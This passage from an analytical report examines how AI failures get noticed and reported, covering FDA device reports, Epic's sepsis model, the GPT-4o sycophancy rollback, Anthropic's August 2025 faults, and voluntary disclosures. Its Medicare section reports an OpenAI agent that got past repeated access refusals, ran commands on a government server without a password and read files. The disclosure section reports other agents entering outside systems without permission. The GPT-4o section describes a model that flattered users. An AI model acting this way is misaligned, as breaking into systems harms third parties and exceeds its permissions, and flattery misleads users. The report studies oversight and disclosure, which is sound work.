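Reports often lack the facts needed to work out what went wrong. None of the 943 reports stated where the event happened. The date was missing from 32% of them, compared with 22% of reports on medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%. Manufacturers sometimes tried to find out more and failed. In one case, the maker of the glucose meter noted that the user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff.

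The category chosen for a report can also mislead. Two of the 943 reports were classed as deaths, but in one the caller later made clear that the death was unrelated to the meter, and in the other nothing indicated that the meter was involved. Another report, classed as an injury, concerned a heart analysis that wrongly came back negative in January 2019. The patient later had serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer traced the false result to an analyst's mistake, not the software. The FDA's database does not record how often the person working with an AI device made the error, so it is of little use for studying human oversight.

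*AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, Macquarie University's summary of an earlier analysis of 266 reports, says that 82% of events involved problems with getting the AI the data it needed and 11% involved problems with the device, including its algorithm. Problems with how people used the devices were proportionally more common in the events that harmed patients. This breakdown is rough, and reporters may be wrong to blame the algorithm or to leave it out.

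The dispute over the TruDi Navigation System, a device used in surgery, shows that a failure report may not establish the cause. The device's maker added AI to it in 2021. Reuters reports in *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* that two patients who had strokes have since sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the system in 2024, replied that the FDA reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links it to the injuries. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims and noted that FDA reports are not intended to determine causes. Across all AI devices, Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports, of which at least 115 cited software or algorithm problems, according to the news aggregator Ground News. That is about 8%, close to the 11% in the older analysis.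 Neither figure measures the share of reports in which the AI was shown to be at fault, and no study here does.

Some failures cannot appear in a single report. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still have been right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong. A doctor who saw only one of those patients would have nothing to report.

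### Late reports and missing reports

US medical device manufacturers normally have 30 days to report an adverse event to the FDA. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examines more than 4.4 million reports on devices of all kinds from September 2019 to December 2022. The figures below come from the journal's press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (BMJ Group).

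| Time from manufacturer's notice to the FDA's receipt | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Dates missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The press release says that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, but the table supports this only if every report with a missing or invalid date was late. Among reports with usable dates, 16% were late, and two thirds of those were more than six months late. The late reports included 1,004 deaths. Three manufacturers filed more than half of the late reports, so the problem may be concentrated in a few companies, and reports on AI devices could be late more or less often than average. Of the reports on the highest-risk devices, 22.4% were late, compared with 6.9% for the lowest-risk devices.

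The 30 days start only when the manufacturer learns of the event, and manufacturers never learn of many events. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pools surveys of health professionals about medical devices. About 45% said they had encountered an adverse event involving a device, and about 17% said they had ever reported one. The two figures come from somewhat different sets of surveys, and results varied widely from survey to survey. If the samples were comparable, about six in ten of the professionals who had encountered an event had never reported one (1 − 17/45 ≈ 62%).

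The share of events that go unreported is probably higher still, because a nurse who saw ten events and reported one counts as having reported. The surveys also cover only events that people recognised. A cracked pump is obviously a device problem, but the kidney patient's doctor might attribute her decline to her disease and never think of the drafting tool.

The software firm could therefore meet every deadline and still report almost nothing, because the clinic's doctors had told it almost nothing.

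### Epic's sepsis model

Four well-documented failures show more of what happens between a fault and its repair. The oldest involves a model that Epic Systems built into its health records software to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it. Epic told customers that the model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

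*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert level the study examined, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, yet it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

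An individual doctor could hardly have discovered this. She would notice the false alarms, but when the model gave no alert, she couldn't tell from that whether the patient was free of sepsis or the model had missed it. Somebody had to collect the model's scores, determine independently which patients had developed sepsis, and compare the two. The study covered hospital stays up to October 2019, and its results appeared in June 2021, so other hospitals could have used the model for another 20 months before seeing the results.

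Epic disputed the findings and said hospitals needed to tune the model before using it. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as a correct prediction. One of the model's inputs was doctors' orders for antibiotics, so it could give a high score to a patient whose doctor already suspected an infection. Such scores may improve the AUC, depending on when they are taken, but they don't help the doctor.

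In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model to rely less on antibiotic orders and use a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Epic also recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it, which gave them more work. The Michigan result therefore applies only to the earlier version, and a good result with the new one at one hospital is weak evidence about another, because each may train its own.

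### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and encouraged them even when their ideas were bad. Users noticed within days and posted examples online. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. The restoration took about a day.

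In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, OpenAI described its own part in the failure. Before release, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had gone well, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the model because it gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions.

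Error feedback from users may have helped cause the fault. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI thought this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. People often like being agreed with, so they may give a thumbs-up to an answer because it was pleasant rather than because it was right. A clinic that asked patients to rate AI-drafted replies could have the same problem, since the friendly ibuprofen draft would probably score well.

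The repair was simple because OpenAI both built and ran ChatGPT. OpenAI restored the old model for everybody with one decision, and no clinic or software firm had to pass anything on. But this didn't retract the advice the withdrawn model had already given, and someone who had made a decision after an encouraging chat might never have seen OpenAI's explanation.

### The faults in Claude in August 2025

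Users also gave the first warning when three faults made Anthropic's Claude models worse in August 2025, but the company took much longer to act. It began deploying a fix for the first fault, which involved misrouting, after 30 days, and published its postmortem on 17 September.

The flattery in GPT-4o reached everybody who used the update, and people could recognise it in one conversation. The Claude faults affected only some requests. About 30% of people who used Anthropic's programming tool during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Someone with one misrouted message was likely to have the next one misrouted too, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing, and both groups described their experience accurately.

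Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, when a traffic change made the misrouting worse, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two. Its tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. As a model gets better at correcting its own errors, the faults causing them become harder to detect.

Only Anthropic could trace and repair these faults. For six weeks, a software firm that had built a product on Claude had no full explanation to give its customers. Anthropic did not have to publish an explanation, and the one it published is unusually frank. But outsiders can't easily check what was left out, because the account is Anthropic's own.

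### The agent in Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending as part of an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server without a password. It read parts of internal program files, listed other files and wrote a small test file.

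Documents that the government released to parliament in November, at a senator's request, let readers follow the news almost day by day. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline in Australian time.

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
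| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness is real | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces it | 97 |

Noticing the breach took the longest. OpenAI found it only when it looked back through what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Nobody was watching this run closely enough to stop it. The portal had repeatedly refused the agent access, but nobody at the agency noticed the attempts or the break-in that followed. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the breach.

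The 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email are harder to excuse. OpenAI was both the provider and the deployer, so no contract, customer or confidential log kept knowledge of the breach from the people who could disclose it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and did not mention the breach, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026).

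OpenAI sent its email to an inbox where members of the public report security weaknesses, which was a poor choice for a company whose own agent had already exploited one. The email arrived at 2.42 am on a Thursday, and staff opened it during a daily check almost 36 hours later. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* adds that Services Australia told the national cyber-security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, on 15 September.

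OpenAI had to restrain its agent and Services Australia had to fix the weakness in its server, and neither could do the other's part. The agency had no reason to start until the email arrived, so the server apparently stayed vulnerable for about 12 weeks after the agent found the weakness, and anyone else who discovered it could have used it too.

The practical harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the portal holds totals, not individual medical histories. The government said that three other health and crime-statistics systems may have been affected. Services Australia was neither OpenAI's customer nor its supplier in this test, so rules and contracts that pass error reports along a supply chain would not have covered it.

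### The four cases compared

| | Epic sepsis model | GPT-4o update | Claude faults | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | Researchers at a hospital | Users, after some testers had doubts | Users, then engineers | OpenAI's security team |
| How long it took | Results 20 months after the last hospital stay studied | About two days | Complaints within weeks, first fix after 30 days | 54 days |
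| Who was told | Readers of a medical journal | OpenAI, mostly in public posts | Anthropic, through complaints | Services Australia, after 29 more days |
| Who could fix it | Epic, and each hospital through local training | OpenAI | Anthropic, with cloud sellers passing on the fix | OpenAI for the agent, Services Australia for the portal |
| Whether other users learned | Yes, from the journal and the press | Yes, within a week | Yes, after six weeks | The public learned after 97 days |

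Large numbers of complaints exposed the GPT-4o and Claude faults, and people searching old records found the sepsis model's faults and the Medicare breach. None of the repairs began with one reviewer reporting one rejected output. A clinic with one doctor has neither a large number of complainants nor a research team. However, these are four famous cases, and a fault fixed after a single report would probably never have become famous.

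The speed of the repair depended on more than the number of organisations involved. OpenAI controlled both the flattering model and the agent. It dealt with the flattery, which millions of people could see, in days. Only OpenAI knew what the agent had done until September, and it took weeks to tell anyone else.

### Voluntary disclosure by AI companies

Jose and Thomas report that OpenAI has disclosed several incidents involving its agents well after they happened, and Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their agents accessed outside systems. Google acknowledged on 18 September 2026 that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems without permission during a safety test in May. Mynavi News reports that in July an OpenAI model got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

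Other developers can use these disclosures to check whether their own agents behave the same way, but the disclosures are a bad basis for comparing companies. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it reviewed old test runs. A company that never did so would have nothing to disclose and might look safer than one that searched thoroughly and published what it found, much like the device makers that file few reports.

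A company that reports voluntarily also chooses when to report, whom to tell and how much detail to give. Anthropic's postmortem explains a compiler bug at length. OpenAI's first notice about Medicare was an email to a public inbox, and much of what outsiders know about the following two weeks comes from the Australian parliament. Outside pressure often seems to matter for repairs too. Allmendinger and colleagues mention Cruise, which recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. They attribute such changes more to regulators, courts or the press than to disclosure itself.

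Formal recalls depend less on a company's goodwill, and they alert other users to a product's fault. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a study cited in the September 2026 review *From model failure to system harm*, found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 FDA-authorised AI devices. Recalls came sooner or more often for devices without public information on supporting clinical studies, and they were more often connected with how people used the devices than with labelling or temperature. If the drafting tool is not a medical device, the clinic would have to rely on the software firm to tell it about another clinic's patient.

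### Caught errors and missing denominators

Incident records mostly cover cases where human oversight failed, so they leave out nearly all the errors that reviewers catch. Only 4% of the 266 device reports in the Macquarie analysis described a near miss, in which a user saw the danger and stepped in, while 16% described harm to a patient. The share of near misses is probably this low because hardly anyone reports them. If reviewers catch a reasonable share of errors, near misses should outnumber injuries, since many of the errors that get through hurt nobody.

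A researcher who counted incidents would therefore underestimate what reviewers achieve. She could also miss a tool that was getting worse, as long as the doctors kept catching its mistakes. The first sign might be an injury after a tired doctor missed one.

The other missing figure is how many times each tool was used. Suppose two drafting tools each have ten harmful replies on record, the first from 100,000 drafts and the second from 10 million. The first appears to be 100 times as dangerous. But if clinics report half of the first tool's harmful replies and only 1% of the second's, the true totals are 20 and 1,000, or one in 5,000 drafts for the first tool and one in 10,000 for the second. The first is then only twice as dangerous. These numbers are invented, but providers seldom publish the real ones, and *From model failure to system harm* found no estimate of AI-related harm in health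 care based on a known number of uses.

A provider could publish the number of uses fairly easily, since its logs often contain it, but it would have to do so for each version of the product. The same review cites a study in which 44.9% of FDA-approved AI devices for radiology had received software updates. If a product has had three versions and ten reported failures, all ten may come from a version that nobody runs any more.
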